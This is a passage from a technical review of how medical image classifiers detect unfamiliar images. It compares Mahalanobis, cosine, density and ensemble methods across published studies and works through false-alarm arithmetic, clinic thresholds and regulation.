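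Their simplest evidence comes from a network they trained to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks, which it did with 95% accuracy. They then gave it pictures of dogs, whose features overlapped almost entirely with those of cats. The Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance. Training hadn't required the network to tell cats from dogs, so it hadn't learned features that would separate them. Similarly, in the two-number example, a network that didn't measure cup size would place the photographs at (2, 0) and (2, 10) on the same spot.

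Even when the features contain the information needed to detect an unfamiliar image, a detector may not use the relevant part of it. With four networks trained on ImageNet, Li and colleagues used examples of the unfamiliar images to choose the most useful directions in feature space. This raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 points on average. But the directions that worked best for ImageNet-OOD made detection worse on pictures of textures and of plants and animals. Similarly, a hospital that tuned its detector to one unseen disease could make the detector worse at finding another.

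They also examine several proposed remedies:

- Ensembles and other Bayesian methods measure doubt about where the boundary lies, and more training data reduces that doubt. If the two members in the earlier example added and subtracted only 0.05 times the second number, their probabilities of disease at (2, 10) would be 0.989 and 0.971, and the disagreement would almost vanish. The photograph would be as unfamiliar as before.
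- An extra "other" class works when the examples in it resemble what arrives later. Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as "other". It recognised bottles and cans as unfamiliar but had trouble with hamsters and mice.
- Outlier exposure improved detection on most of their tests for unseen classes. It also cut accuracy by more than 10% on images that had merely changed in appearance.

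Another option is to dispense with the classifier and model how common each kind of image is in the training data. Li and colleagues object that rarity is also the wrong quantity. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an image x is OOD rises with the ratio

p(x | OOD) / p(x),

where p(x) is the density of familiar images. A model of the familiar images supplies only the denominator. In their one-dimensional example, familiar values follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and unfamiliar values one with mean 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the familiar data treats −2 and 2 as equally rare, although 2 is far more likely to be unfamiliar. Its AUROC works out at about 0.86. An absurd model that places the centre of the familiar data at minus infinity ranks larger values as more unusual and gets 0.92.

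The argument does not fully support its conclusion. The dog example shows that features can coincide, but how often they do so for eye diseases has to be measured. Li and colleagues also describe some errors as irreducible because a linear classifier trained on both familiar and unfamiliar features still made them. But that classifier used only the last layer of features and could draw only a flat boundary. A curved boundary or features from an earlier layer might have separated some of the remaining images.

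Their point about ensembles assumes that familiar data eventually determine the boundary everywhere. But if cup size did not vary among the familiar eyes, a million more of them would leave its effect undetermined, and ensemble members could still disagree about it. The ratio above also includes p(x | OOD), which nobody can calculate without assuming something about what the unfamiliar images will look like. A method designed to answer their preferred question would therefore still depend on a guess about those images.

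A score can also be useful without measuring exactly what we want to know. Doctors treat fever as a sign of infection, although some infections cause no fever and other conditions also cause it. Li and colleagues concede that current methods sometimes do reasonably well on benchmarks, and that extensive pretraining on many classes generally improves them. On fundus photographs, Wang and colleagues' evidential network flagged untrained conditions far more often than trained ones. A clinic could use that difference even though the classifier was trained only on familiar diseases. But Li and colleagues' argument implies that the network may not flag the next unseen disease as often.

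### How detection depends on the task

If a network keeps only the features that its task requires, then training it for another task should change which unfamiliar images it can detect. Wong, Christensen and colleagues tested this in 2025 on ultrasound images of unborn babies, in *Influence of Classification Task and Distribution Shift Type on OOD Detection*. They trained networks on one set of 8,963 images for four different tasks:

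- which part of the body the image shows (abdomen, brain, thigh bone or chest)
- which of three scanner models took it
- which type of ultrasound image it is
- which weight group the mother belongs to, by body mass index.

The labels for the last three came from information stored with each image file. The researchers combined each task with eight uncertainty methods and five random seeds, which made 160 networks. They then tested two kinds of shift. To test a change in image quality, they used images of the same four body parts from another hospital and from African clinics with less advanced scanners. To test a change in anatomy, they used images of other body parts, some from the training source and some from the other hospital.

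Networks trained to recognise the scanner were best at detecting both changes in image quality with almost every uncertainty method. The body-part network, which a clinic would use, was almost never the best at this, but it was by far the best at detecting other body parts from the training source. On other body parts from the second hospital, the scanner network was slightly better, perhaps because those images also differed in how the hospital took them.

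Wong and colleagues' explanation is that a network needs texture and noise to recognise a scanner, but broad shapes to recognise a body part. A retinopathy grader is similar to the body-part network. It should ignore differences between cameras because they don't change the grade, so its uncertainty score may miss a new camera.

But the scanner network's advantage disappeared when the researchers used each score to choose which images to refer to a person, and measured how accurately the body-part network classified the rest. Scores from the body-part networks generally did better here, although they had been worse at detecting the unfamiliar hospitals. This supports the view that an imperfect OOD detector can still be useful, because these scores were better at finding the images that the network was likely to get wrong. Wong and colleagues recommend judging a score by its OOD detection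 when it is used to monitor whether the incoming images have changed, and by accuracy after referral when it is used to decide which patients' images need a human reader.

The study used a lightweight ensemble, a single network with several output layers, so a full deep ensemble might have behaved differently. The results are also for ultrasound, and no one has shown that the same pattern holds for fundus photographs.

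### The Invisible Gorilla effect

In a psychology experiment, people watched a film and counted the basketball passes between players in white shirts. Many did not notice a person in a black gorilla suit walking through the scene. Later experiments found that people are more likely to notice an unexpected object if it resembles what they are watching. In February 2026, Anthony and colleagues reported a similar effect in OOD detection and named it the Invisible Gorilla effect.

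Researchers labelled 11,355 images by the colour of an unfamiliar object in them and tested 40 detection methods on seven benchmarks. Most of the images show skin lesions with ink marks or colour charts, and a few show industrial parts. The networks for skin images classified lesions as malignant or benign and had seen no such objects in training.

The researchers called an object similar if its average colour was close to that of a lesion. The average lesion colour is (176, 116, 77) in red, green and blue values from 0 to 255. A red chart at (222, 52, 57) is 81 units away and a black one at (66, 61, 60) is 124 away. The cut-off for charts was 90, so red, orange and yellow charts counted as similar, and blue, green, grey and black ones as dissimilar.

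For most methods, objects that looked less like a lesion were harder to detect. This contradicts the usual assumption that images are easier to detect the less they resemble the training data. The table gives the AUROC for five methods, averaged over 25 networks. The nearest-neighbour method scores an image by its distance from the closest training images in feature space.

| Method | Red ink | Green, purple or black ink | Similar charts | Dissimilar charts |
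|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.770 | 0.636 | 0.967 | 0.954 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.857 | 0.701 | 0.913 | 0.906 |
| Highest probability | 0.698 | 0.687 | 0.575 | 0.554 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.704 | 0.692 | 0.593 | 0.568 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.731 | 0.724 | 0.612 | 0.592 |

Anthony and colleagues' main result is that the Mahalanobis distance had a 31.5% higher AUROC for red ink than for black ink. They don't say whether this difference is relative or in percentage points. The AUROC for red ink was 0.770, so the AUROC for black ink would be about 0.59 if the difference is relative and 0.46 if it is in percentage points. A relative difference is more plausible, because they report the best result from 66 possible layers, which would seldom be below chance (0.5).

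Only 22 images had red ink and no other colour, so the chance selection of images alone could easily move the AUROC by 0.06. Averaging over 25 networks doesn't solve this, because every network was tested on the same red marks. The 947 similar and 1,186 dissimilar colour charts provide firmer evidence, but on those the Mahalanobis distance lost only 0.013 in AUROC.

Recoloured charts support the claim that colour itself is responsible. The Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.961 when the researchers gave dissimilar charts the colour of a lesion, and 0.938 when they turned similar charts black. The effect is real for charts, but much smaller than the headline figure suggests.

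An experiment on chest X-rays tested whether the effect depends on what the network has learned to look at. The networks had to recognise enlarged hearts, which appear bright, and the unfamiliar images had an added square that covered 1% of the picture. Changing the square from very bright to very dark lowered the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance by an average of 6.31%. The researchers then darkened the hearts in the training images and trained new networks. With these networks, dark squares were easier to detect, and changing them from dark to bright lowered the AUROC by 4.28%. The squares were the same in both tests, so the reversal must have come from the change in the hearts.

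Missing these images can matter to patients, because the networks' diagnostic accuracy was 20 points lower on images with purple ink than on familiar images, and 9 points lower with black ink. Anthony and colleagues argue that a detector should flag any change that hides what a diagnosis depends on, even if the network happens to give the right answer. Li and colleagues would often prefer a network that stays accurate despite changes in appearance, but no network can recover a part of the lesion that ink has covered.

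### Why a large change in colour can add little distance

The Mahalanobis distance divides the square of each shift by the variance of the training features in that direction. A shift of 4 therefore adds 4²/1 = 16 to the squared distance where the variance is 1, but only 4²/16 = 1 where the variance is 16. Skin images vary a lot in colour, so the directions that represent colour may have a high variance. An object of a very different colour could then shift the features a long way but hardly raise the score.

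To check this, Anthony and colleagues split the features from one layer into uncorrelated directions. They measured each direction's variance and how well it separated objects in similar colours from objects in dissimilar ones. The rank correlation between the two was 0.47, so directions that separated the colours better tended to have higher variance, though there were many exceptions.

This is probably only part of the explanation. The nearest-neighbour method doesn't divide by the variance, yet its AUROC fell from 0.857 on red ink to 0.701 on other ink. The mechanism might also explain why black ink adds little distance, but it doesn't explain why red ink adds more. Perhaps a network that has learned to examine reddish lesions also responds more strongly to other red objects, but the variance measurements don't test that.

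### Which methods suffered least, and what the correction achieved

Across the real ink and chart images, the AUROC of methods that use features from inside the network fell by an average of 0.071 from similar to dissimilar colours. For methods based on the network's output or its last feature layer, the average fall was 0.015. A small fall doesn't mean that a method detects well. On charts, the highest probability lost only 0.021 but was close to chance for both colour groups, while the Mahalanobis distance detected nearly all the chart images. On ink that wasn't red, the highest probability did better than the Mahalanobis distance.

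According to Anthony and colleagues, DDPM-MSE was the only method with no fall in any of the three skin tests. It adds noise to an image, rebuilds it with a separately trained generative network, and measures the difference from the original. That network was not trained to diagnose lesions, which may be why lesion colour mattered less. However, other detectors trained separately from the diagnostic network did show the effect. DDPM-MSE takes 4.8 seconds per image, compared with 12 milliseconds for the Mahalanobis distance.

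The proposed correction removes the directions that respond most to colour. If the columns of U are those directions, it replaces the feature vector F with

F − U Uᵀ F

and then computes the score as usual. The researchers found five such directions using colour charts and tested the correction on ink. The table gives AUROCs before and after. The feature norm is a score based on the overall size of the features, and XOOD-M uses their extreme values.

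| Method | Red ink | Green, purple or black ink |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.770 → 0.775 | 0.636 → 0.758 |
| Feature norm | 0.751 → 0.753 | 0.529 → 0.745 |
| XOOD-M | 0.808 → 0.685 | 0.639 → 0.610 |

The correction nearly closed the gap for the Mahalanobis distance without harming detection of red ink, and it added only about 2 milliseconds per image. It made XOOD-M worse on both groups. Removing ten directions instead of five lowered the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance on dissimilar objects to 0.594, and removing twenty lowered it to 0.470. A clinic would need labelled examples of unfamiliar objects in several colours to find the directions, and removing those directions would not help detect unfamiliar images that differ in some other way.

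Anthony and colleagues also randomly changed the brightness, contrast and saturation of the training images. They judge this unreliable because it often left the gap between colours in place or widened it. For a clinic, the gap matters less than how many unfamiliar images the detector finds. With strong changes, the Mahalanobis distance reached 0.873 on red ink, much better than with the correction, and 0.752 on other ink, about as good as with the correction. But the networks' diagnostic accuracy fell by 5.5 points. Milder changes lowered accuracy by only 0.1 points, and the Mahalanobis distance reached 0.856 on red ink and 0.709 on other ink. However, the AUROC of the highest probability on red ink fell from 0.698 to 0.635.

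## What else could a clinic use, and how many false alarms would it face?

Instead of relying on its diagnostic network's confidence scores, a clinic could measure how far an image's features lie from those of the training images, model which images are common, train the network on a few unfamiliar examples, or run a separate program that checks the type of image first. None of these options detects every kind of unfamiliar image, and where such images are rare, most alarms will be false.

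### Feature distance compared with output scores

Gutbrod and colleagues compared 24 methods that work with an already trained network. They used 14 datasets, grouped around three tasks.

| Task | Familiar images | Near-OOD images | Far-OOD images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find dividing cells | Tissue slides from one scanner | Other cancers, some from dogs | Cervical and breast cells with other stains |
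| Recognise surgical instruments | Smoke-free frames from gallbladder operations | Other instruments, partly in other operations | Bowel polyps, cataract surgery |
| Recognise Alzheimer's disease | One type of MRI brain scan | Strokes, tumours, CT scans | MRI scans of the heart and abdomen |

The next table gives the AUROC on near-OOD images for nine of the methods.

| Method | Cells | Instruments | Brain scans | Average |
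|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance, several layers | 0.918 | 0.971 | 0.995 | 0.961 |
| ViM | 0.627 | 0.811 | 0.984 | 0.807 |
| Residual | 0.658 | 0.770 | 0.967 | 0.798 |
| Mahalanobis distance, one layer | 0.632 | 0.765 | 0.962 | 0.786 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.616 | 0.554 | 0.977 | 0.716 |
| ODIN | 0.614 | 0.418 | 0.595 | 0.542 |
| Highest probability | 0.559 | 0.502 | 0.535 | 0.532 |
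| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.558 | 0.501 | 0.532 | 0.530 |
| Energy | 0.569 | 0.402 | 0.494 | 0.488 |

The top five methods all use the network's features, and the bottom four use only its output. Residual uses only the directions in feature space along which the training images hardly vary. If the columns of W are those directions and z is the feature vector of a new image, the score is ‖Wᵀz‖, which should be small for familiar images. ViM rescales this score to the size of a logit and combines it with the energy score.

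The output scores failed because the instrument network often assigned higher probabilities to its predictions on unfamiliar images than on familiar ones. When it predicted "grasper", its average probability was 79% on familiar frames and 94% on frames from robotic kidney surgery in pigs.

Gutbrod and colleagues themselves call the winning method's results potentially misleading. The method combines distances from many layers, using weights learned from familiar and unfamiliar examples, and the unfamiliar ones came from the same OOD datasets as the test images. The early layers also respond to simple properties such as edges and colours, which change with the equipment. The method separated tissue slides almost perfectly when the scanner, hospital and species had all changed along with the cell type, but it did much worse when only the cell type differed. An unseen eye disease photographed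 with the clinic's usual camera is more like the second case.

### Did rankings from everyday pictures hold?

Gutbrod and colleagues also compared their ranking with the same methods' results on ImageNet, and the two differed. Methods based on probabilities or logits tended to do better on everyday pictures, while methods based on features did better on medical images. ViM came closest to doing well on both, with average AUROCs of 0.807 on the medical images and 0.721 on ImageNet.

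They suggest that medical images form more compact groups in feature space because the images vary less and belong to fewer classes. The standard deviation of pixel brightness was about 0.15 in their cell and surgery images and 0.23 in ImageNet. They offer this explanation as a starting point for research and have not tested it.

Rankings don't carry over reliably between medical tasks either. On Berger and colleagues' chest X-rays, ODIN was by far the best method and the Mahalanobis distance was one of the worst, but here ODIN was close to chance. None of the three tasks involves fundus photographs or skin lesions, so a clinic can't choose its detector from this table alone.

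### Density models

For hospital records, Zadorozhny and colleagues recommend density models over uncertainty scores. Density models estimate the probability p(x) of each record or image. Their best one was a normalising flow, a network that converts data into simple random noise by reversible steps, so it can calculate p(x). It flagged COVID-19 patients with an AUROC above 0.9.

Density models can fail badly on photographs. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, trained several on CIFAR-10, which contains animals and vehicles, and tested them on the house numbers in SVHN. The models assigned higher probability to the house numbers than to CIFAR-10's own pictures, so a detector that flags improbable images would have flagged the familiar pictures before the unfamiliar ones.

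An invented example shows how this can happen even with a perfect model. Suppose an image has 1,000 pixels, and each pixel of a familiar image follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Then

log p(x) = −½ Σ x_i² + constant.

In a typical familiar image, the squares add up to about 1,000, so the first term is −500. A smoother picture with values half as large has a sum of 250 and a first term of −125. The model gives the smooth picture a much higher density, although such a picture would almost never occur among the familiar images. Nearly all familiar images have a sum near 1,000 because far more possible images have sums in that range. SVHN images resemble the smooth picture because their pixel values vary less than those of CIFAR-10 images. A blurred fundus photograph is also smoother than a sharp one, so a density model might score it as more typical.

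### Training with a few unfamiliar examples

*Few-shot out-of-distribution detection for automated screening in retinal OCT images* (Araújo, Aresta and colleagues, 2023) tested how much a few unfamiliar examples would help detection. Optical coherence tomography (OCT) produces cross-sections of the retina. The researchers trained a network on 2,343 scans to recognise normal eyes and three forms of macular degeneration, which damages the centre of the retina. The near-OOD scans showed diabetic swelling, a blocked retinal vein or Stargardt disease (an inherited disorder). The far-OOD images were 216 fundus photographs.

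One of their scores was the cosine distance, which compares the direction of a feature z with that of each class average μ_c:

u = 1 − max_c [ z · μ_c / (‖z‖ ‖μ_c‖) ].

Unlike most output scores, cosine distance can flag an image that the model classifies confidently. In the two-number example with class centres at (−2, 0) and (2, 0), the unfamiliar photograph at (5, 10) had an uncertainty score of only 0.00005, but its cosine distance is 1 − 0.45 = 0.55. A typical diseased eye at (2, 0) has a distance of 0.

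The table gives AUROCs with no unfamiliar training examples and with 12, four per disease. In the last row, the network had an extra "other" class for those 12 scans.

| Score | Unfamiliar scans in training | Three other diseases | Fundus photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest probability | None | 0.691 | 0.613 |
| Entropy, Monte Carlo dropout | None | 0.715 | 0.825 |
| Entropy, ensemble of 20 | None | 0.717 | 0.991 |
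| Mahalanobis distance | None | 0.656 | 0.894 |
| Cosine distance | None | 0.851 | 0.994 |
| Cosine distance | 12 | 0.911 | 0.992 |
| Probability of "other" | 12 | 0.935 | 0.671 |

The "other" class was the best method for detecting the three diseases but one of the worst for detecting fundus photographs, which look nothing like OCT scans. Again, an "other" class worked only on images similar to those it was trained on. The cosine distance, computed from the same network's features, detected both groups well.

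Twelve scans helped more here than a couple of hundred rare cases did in Guha Roy and colleagues' skin test, probably because Araújo and colleagues tested on the same three diseases that the 12 scans showed, whereas Guha Roy and colleagues tested on conditions absent from training. The figure of 0.935 is therefore little evidence of how well the method would detect a fourth disease. Only 19 test scans showed Stargardt disease, but it counts for a third of each result in the disease column because the researchers balanced the diseases.

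The extra training did not harm the diagnosis of macular degeneration, so a clinic that has a few scans of a disease it expects to see has good reason to include them in training. It would still need another score to detect other kinds of unfamiliar images.

### Comparing an image with training data held elsewhere

Feature distances usually rely on a summary of the training data, such as class averages, because a hospital seldom has the training images. In *DIsoN*, Wagner, Saha and colleagues (2025) propose a way to use the full images without moving them. For each new image, the hospital and the developer jointly train a network to tell that image apart from the training set. If the network learns this quickly, the image is probably unfamiliar.

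1. The developer sends the hospital a copy of the diagnostic network with a new yes-or-no output.
2. The hospital trains its copy to answer "yes" for the new image, while the developer trains another copy to answer "no" for the training images.
3. The developer averages the two sets of weights, giving its own copy a weight of 0.8 and the hospital's 0.2, and sends the result back.
4. They repeat this until the network has recognised the new image in five successive checks and also classifies at least 85% of the training images correctly.

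The score is the number of rounds, and fewer rounds mean a less familiar image. In the better of two versions, the developer uses only training images from the class that the diagnostic network predicted. Random cropping and colour changes stop the network from memorising the new image. Without them, the AUROC on skin images fell by about 0.14.

Wagner and colleagues trained on skin images without rulers and used images with black rulers as the OOD group. The AUROC was 0.880 for DIsoN, 0.834 for the best competitor, 0.727 for the Mahalanobis distance and 0.615 for the highest probability. DIsoN also led on chest X-rays with pacemakers (0.839) but reached only 0.666 on breast ultrasound images with text on them. On Gutbrod and colleagues' near-OOD tissue slides, it averaged 0.690.

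The main drawback is that each image takes between 40 seconds and 4 minutes, so 10,000 images would take between 111 and 667 hours on one machine. The hospital also needs a working connection to the developer for every image. It never sends the image itself, but weights trained on a single patient's image could still reveal something about it.

### Catching errors instead

A clinic may care more about whether the diagnosis is wrong than whether the image is unfamiliar. Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker (2022), in *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification*, compared how well nine confidence scores detect misclassified images. Their six datasets included the Kaggle fundus photographs. No score consistently beat the plain softmax probability, and the result held when they repeated the main comparison with two other network designs.

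Ensembles were more accurate than single networks on all six datasets, but not consistently better at ranking their own errors. High accuracy after referral can reflect either ability, because an accurate ensemble has fewer errors left even if its score is no better at identifying them. Bernhardt and colleagues therefore used the AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones. It was above 0.75 on every dataset, so all these networks could usefully refer some cases to a person, though many errors still got through.

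Several of the nine methods had done well in published OOD tests. Bernhardt and colleagues conclude that better OOD detection doesn't necessarily bring better error detection. They ran no OOD tests themselves, but Xu and Fan compared methods on both tasks, and their results also suggest this.

Well-calibrated probabilities are not necessarily better for finding errors. Suppose two networks give identical answers, and each answer has some chance q of being right. The first network reports q as its confidence. The second reports 0.9 + 0.1q, so it gives 93% confidence to an answer with a 30% chance of being right. In a simulation, the calibration error was 0.02 for the first network and 0.45 for the second, but the AUROC for finding errors was 0.82 for both because both networks rank the images in the same order.

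Later work has not overturned the main finding. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) concludes from earlier evaluations that elaborate scores rarely beat simple ones at finding errors, and cites a medical benchmark in which no score was best under every kind of shift. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) therefore measures how much a new score improves on a combination of simpler ones, which is more useful to a hospital than testing whether the new score works on its own.

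### Training uncertainty to match errors

Another response is to train the network so that its uncertainty rises when it is wrong. Xu, Arias-Londoño and Godino-Llorente (2026), in *Confidence—Uncertainty Boundary Calibration for Bayesian Deep Learning in Medical Image Analysis*, do this with Bayesian neural networks. Their method builds on the fact that the highest probability determines the range of possible entropies, but not the exact value. With five grades and a highest probability of 0.6, the entropy can be anywhere from 0.97 to 1.77 bits, which are the values for the two photographs in the earlier entropy example.

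During training, an extra penalty pushes correct predictions above 90% confidence towards the lowest possible entropy, and wrong predictions below 90% towards the highest. It also lowers the confidence of wrong predictions above 90% and raises that of correct predictions below 90%. After training, one temperature adjusts the more certain predictions and another adjusts the less certain ones.

The penalty raised the share of predictions that were either right and certain or wrong and uncertain from 68% to 76% on the APTOS fundus photographs and from 79% to 84% on HAM10000. But if a network called every prediction certain, its score would equal its accuracy, which was 81% on APTOS and 85% on HAM10000. By this measure, the trained uncertainty was slightly worse than no alarm. A clinic might still prefer to have the alarm, because the measure counts missed errors and needless alarms equally,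 and a missed error usually matters more.

Their only OOD test used chest X-rays with five kinds of abnormality absent from training. Entropy reached an AUROC of 0.745 after the temperature adjustment, against 0.612 for the Mahalanobis distance and 0.650 for the best feature-based method. Gutbrod and colleagues found the opposite order. The unfamiliar X-rays came from the same collection as the healthy training images, so a distance score had little difference in equipment to detect. That may explain the reversal, although Araújo and colleagues' cosine distance did well on unseen diseases in scans from similar sources.

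### How many alarms would be right?

Suppose a clinic takes 10,000 images, of which 100 are unfamiliar. Its detector catches 90% of the unfamiliar images and also flags 10% of the familiar ones. It raises

0.90 × 100 + 0.10 × 9,900 = 90 + 990 = 1,080

alarms, of which 90, or 8.3%, are right. The other ten unfamiliar images get through.

A good detector can produce these figures. If the scores in both groups follow normal distributions with the same spread, 90% detection with 10% false alarms corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.965. UIOS had similar rates at its own clinics on conditions it wasn't trained on, and its rates would give about 1,050 alarms.

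The table applies other rates to the same 10,000 images. In the ruler test, at thresholds that caught 95% of the images with rulers, DIsoN flagged about 40% of the familiar images and the highest probability flagged all of them.

| Detector | Unfamiliar images caught | Familiar images flagged | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% detection, 10% false alarms | 90 | 990 | 8.3% |
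| 90% detection, 1% false alarms | 90 | 99 | 48% |
| DIsoN, ruler test | 95 | 3,974 | 2.3% |
| Highest probability, ruler test | 95 | 9,900 | 1.0% |

The share also depends on how common unfamiliar images are. If the clinic had 1,000 of them instead of 100, the first detector would raise 900 correct alarms and 900 false ones. A clinic that doesn't know how many unfamiliar images it receives can't predict how many of its alarms will be correct, whatever AUROC the manufacturer reports.

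Some false alarms are useful. A familiar image may be flagged because it is ambiguous, and a specialist may then correct a wrong grade. In the first example, the network would still handle 8,920 of the 10,000 images without a specialist. The greater danger may be that staff stop checking flagged images carefully because eleven out of twelve show nothing unusual.

### Setting the threshold, and changing the camera

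A clinic can set a threshold without any unfamiliar images. It scores 1,000 familiar images that the network didn't train on and places the threshold so that 50 score above it. About 5% of future familiar images should then set off the alarm, though with 1,000 images, chance could put the true rate between about 3.6% and 6.4%. This procedure controls the false-alarm rate but not the detection rate, which depends on unfamiliar images that nobody has seen yet.

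The 5% false-alarm rate also holds only while the clinic's images stay similar. Suppose familiar scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and a new camera raises every score by 1. The share above the threshold rises from 5% to 26%, or from 495 to about 2,570 of the 9,900 familiar images. The share of images with trained conditions that UIOS flagged at its fixed threshold also more than doubled in another collection.

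A new camera can also lower the scores, as PAPILA's photographs lowered CUPID's aleatoric score. In the example, a fall of 1 would cut false alarms to 0.4%. But it would also cut the detection rate from 80% to 44% for an unseen disease that normally scores 2.5 above the familiar average.

A clinic that changes cameras can reset the threshold using photographs from the new one. It should first have a specialist grade some of those photographs, because if the network has become less accurate, a new threshold would remove the warning without correcting the errors. The clinic should also track the share of images flagged each week, since a sudden rise or fall is a sign of change even when no single image looks odd.

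### Checks in layers

No single score suits every problem, but a clinic can run several checks in order. The first checks whether the file is a fundus photograph. VUNO's simple image-type program was nearly enough for this. The second checks whether the photograph is sharp and bright enough to grade. The third refers the most uncertain diagnoses to a specialist.

| Problem | Image type | Image quality | Uncertainty referral |
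|---|---|---|---|
| Truck or chest X-ray | Catches it | May catch it | Unreliable |
| Blurred fundus photograph | Misses it | Catches it | May catch it |
| New camera | Misses it | Misses it if the picture is sharp | Only if the answers become less certain |
| Unseen disease | Misses it | Misses it | Only if the answer is uncertain |
| Borderline grade | Misses it | Misses it | Usually catches it |
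| Confident wrong grade | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it |

The order matters because staff can easily retake a photograph only while the patient is still there. A cosine or Mahalanobis distance could run alongside the third check to catch unseen diseases that the model classifies confidently, although distance scores can miss objects of certain colours. DIsoN is too slow to run on every image but could re-examine those that another check has flagged.

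False alarms add up across the layers. If the quality check wrongly rejects 5% of usable photographs and the referral step flags 10% of the rest, 14.5% of the clinic's familiar images are rejected or flagged (1 − 0.95 × 0.90). The first two checks should therefore have very low false-alarm rates, which is realistic for the image-type check but harder for the quality check.

### Use in clinics and regulation

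*A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) describes how Google's retinopathy software, which includes a quality check, was used with patients in Thai clinics. In the first six months, the software rejected 21% of 1,838 photographs as too poor to grade. Many clinics had no properly darkened room, so a threshold that seemed cautious in development meant extra work for nurses and extra journeys for patients.

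The studies by Gutbrod, Araújo, Wagner and their colleagues all used stored images, as did the fundus and skin tests by Leibig, Wang, Pacheco and theirs. They therefore provide no comparable prospective evidence for OOD scores, and can't show how often unfamiliar images arrive, whether staff act on the alarms, or whether patients benefit.

Regulators address unfamiliar inputs only in general terms. In 2021, the US Food and Drug Administration and its Canadian and British counterparts published joint principles for machine learning in medical devices. Under these principles, manufacturers should tell users which inputs are acceptable and what the known limitations are, and should monitor models in use. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and inconsistencies in their surroundings, and to let the people who oversee them notice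 anomalies. Neither document requires an OOD detector or sets a minimum detection rate. A hospital comparing two products therefore has to ask each manufacturer which images it counted as unfamiliar and how many familiar ones its detector flagged.
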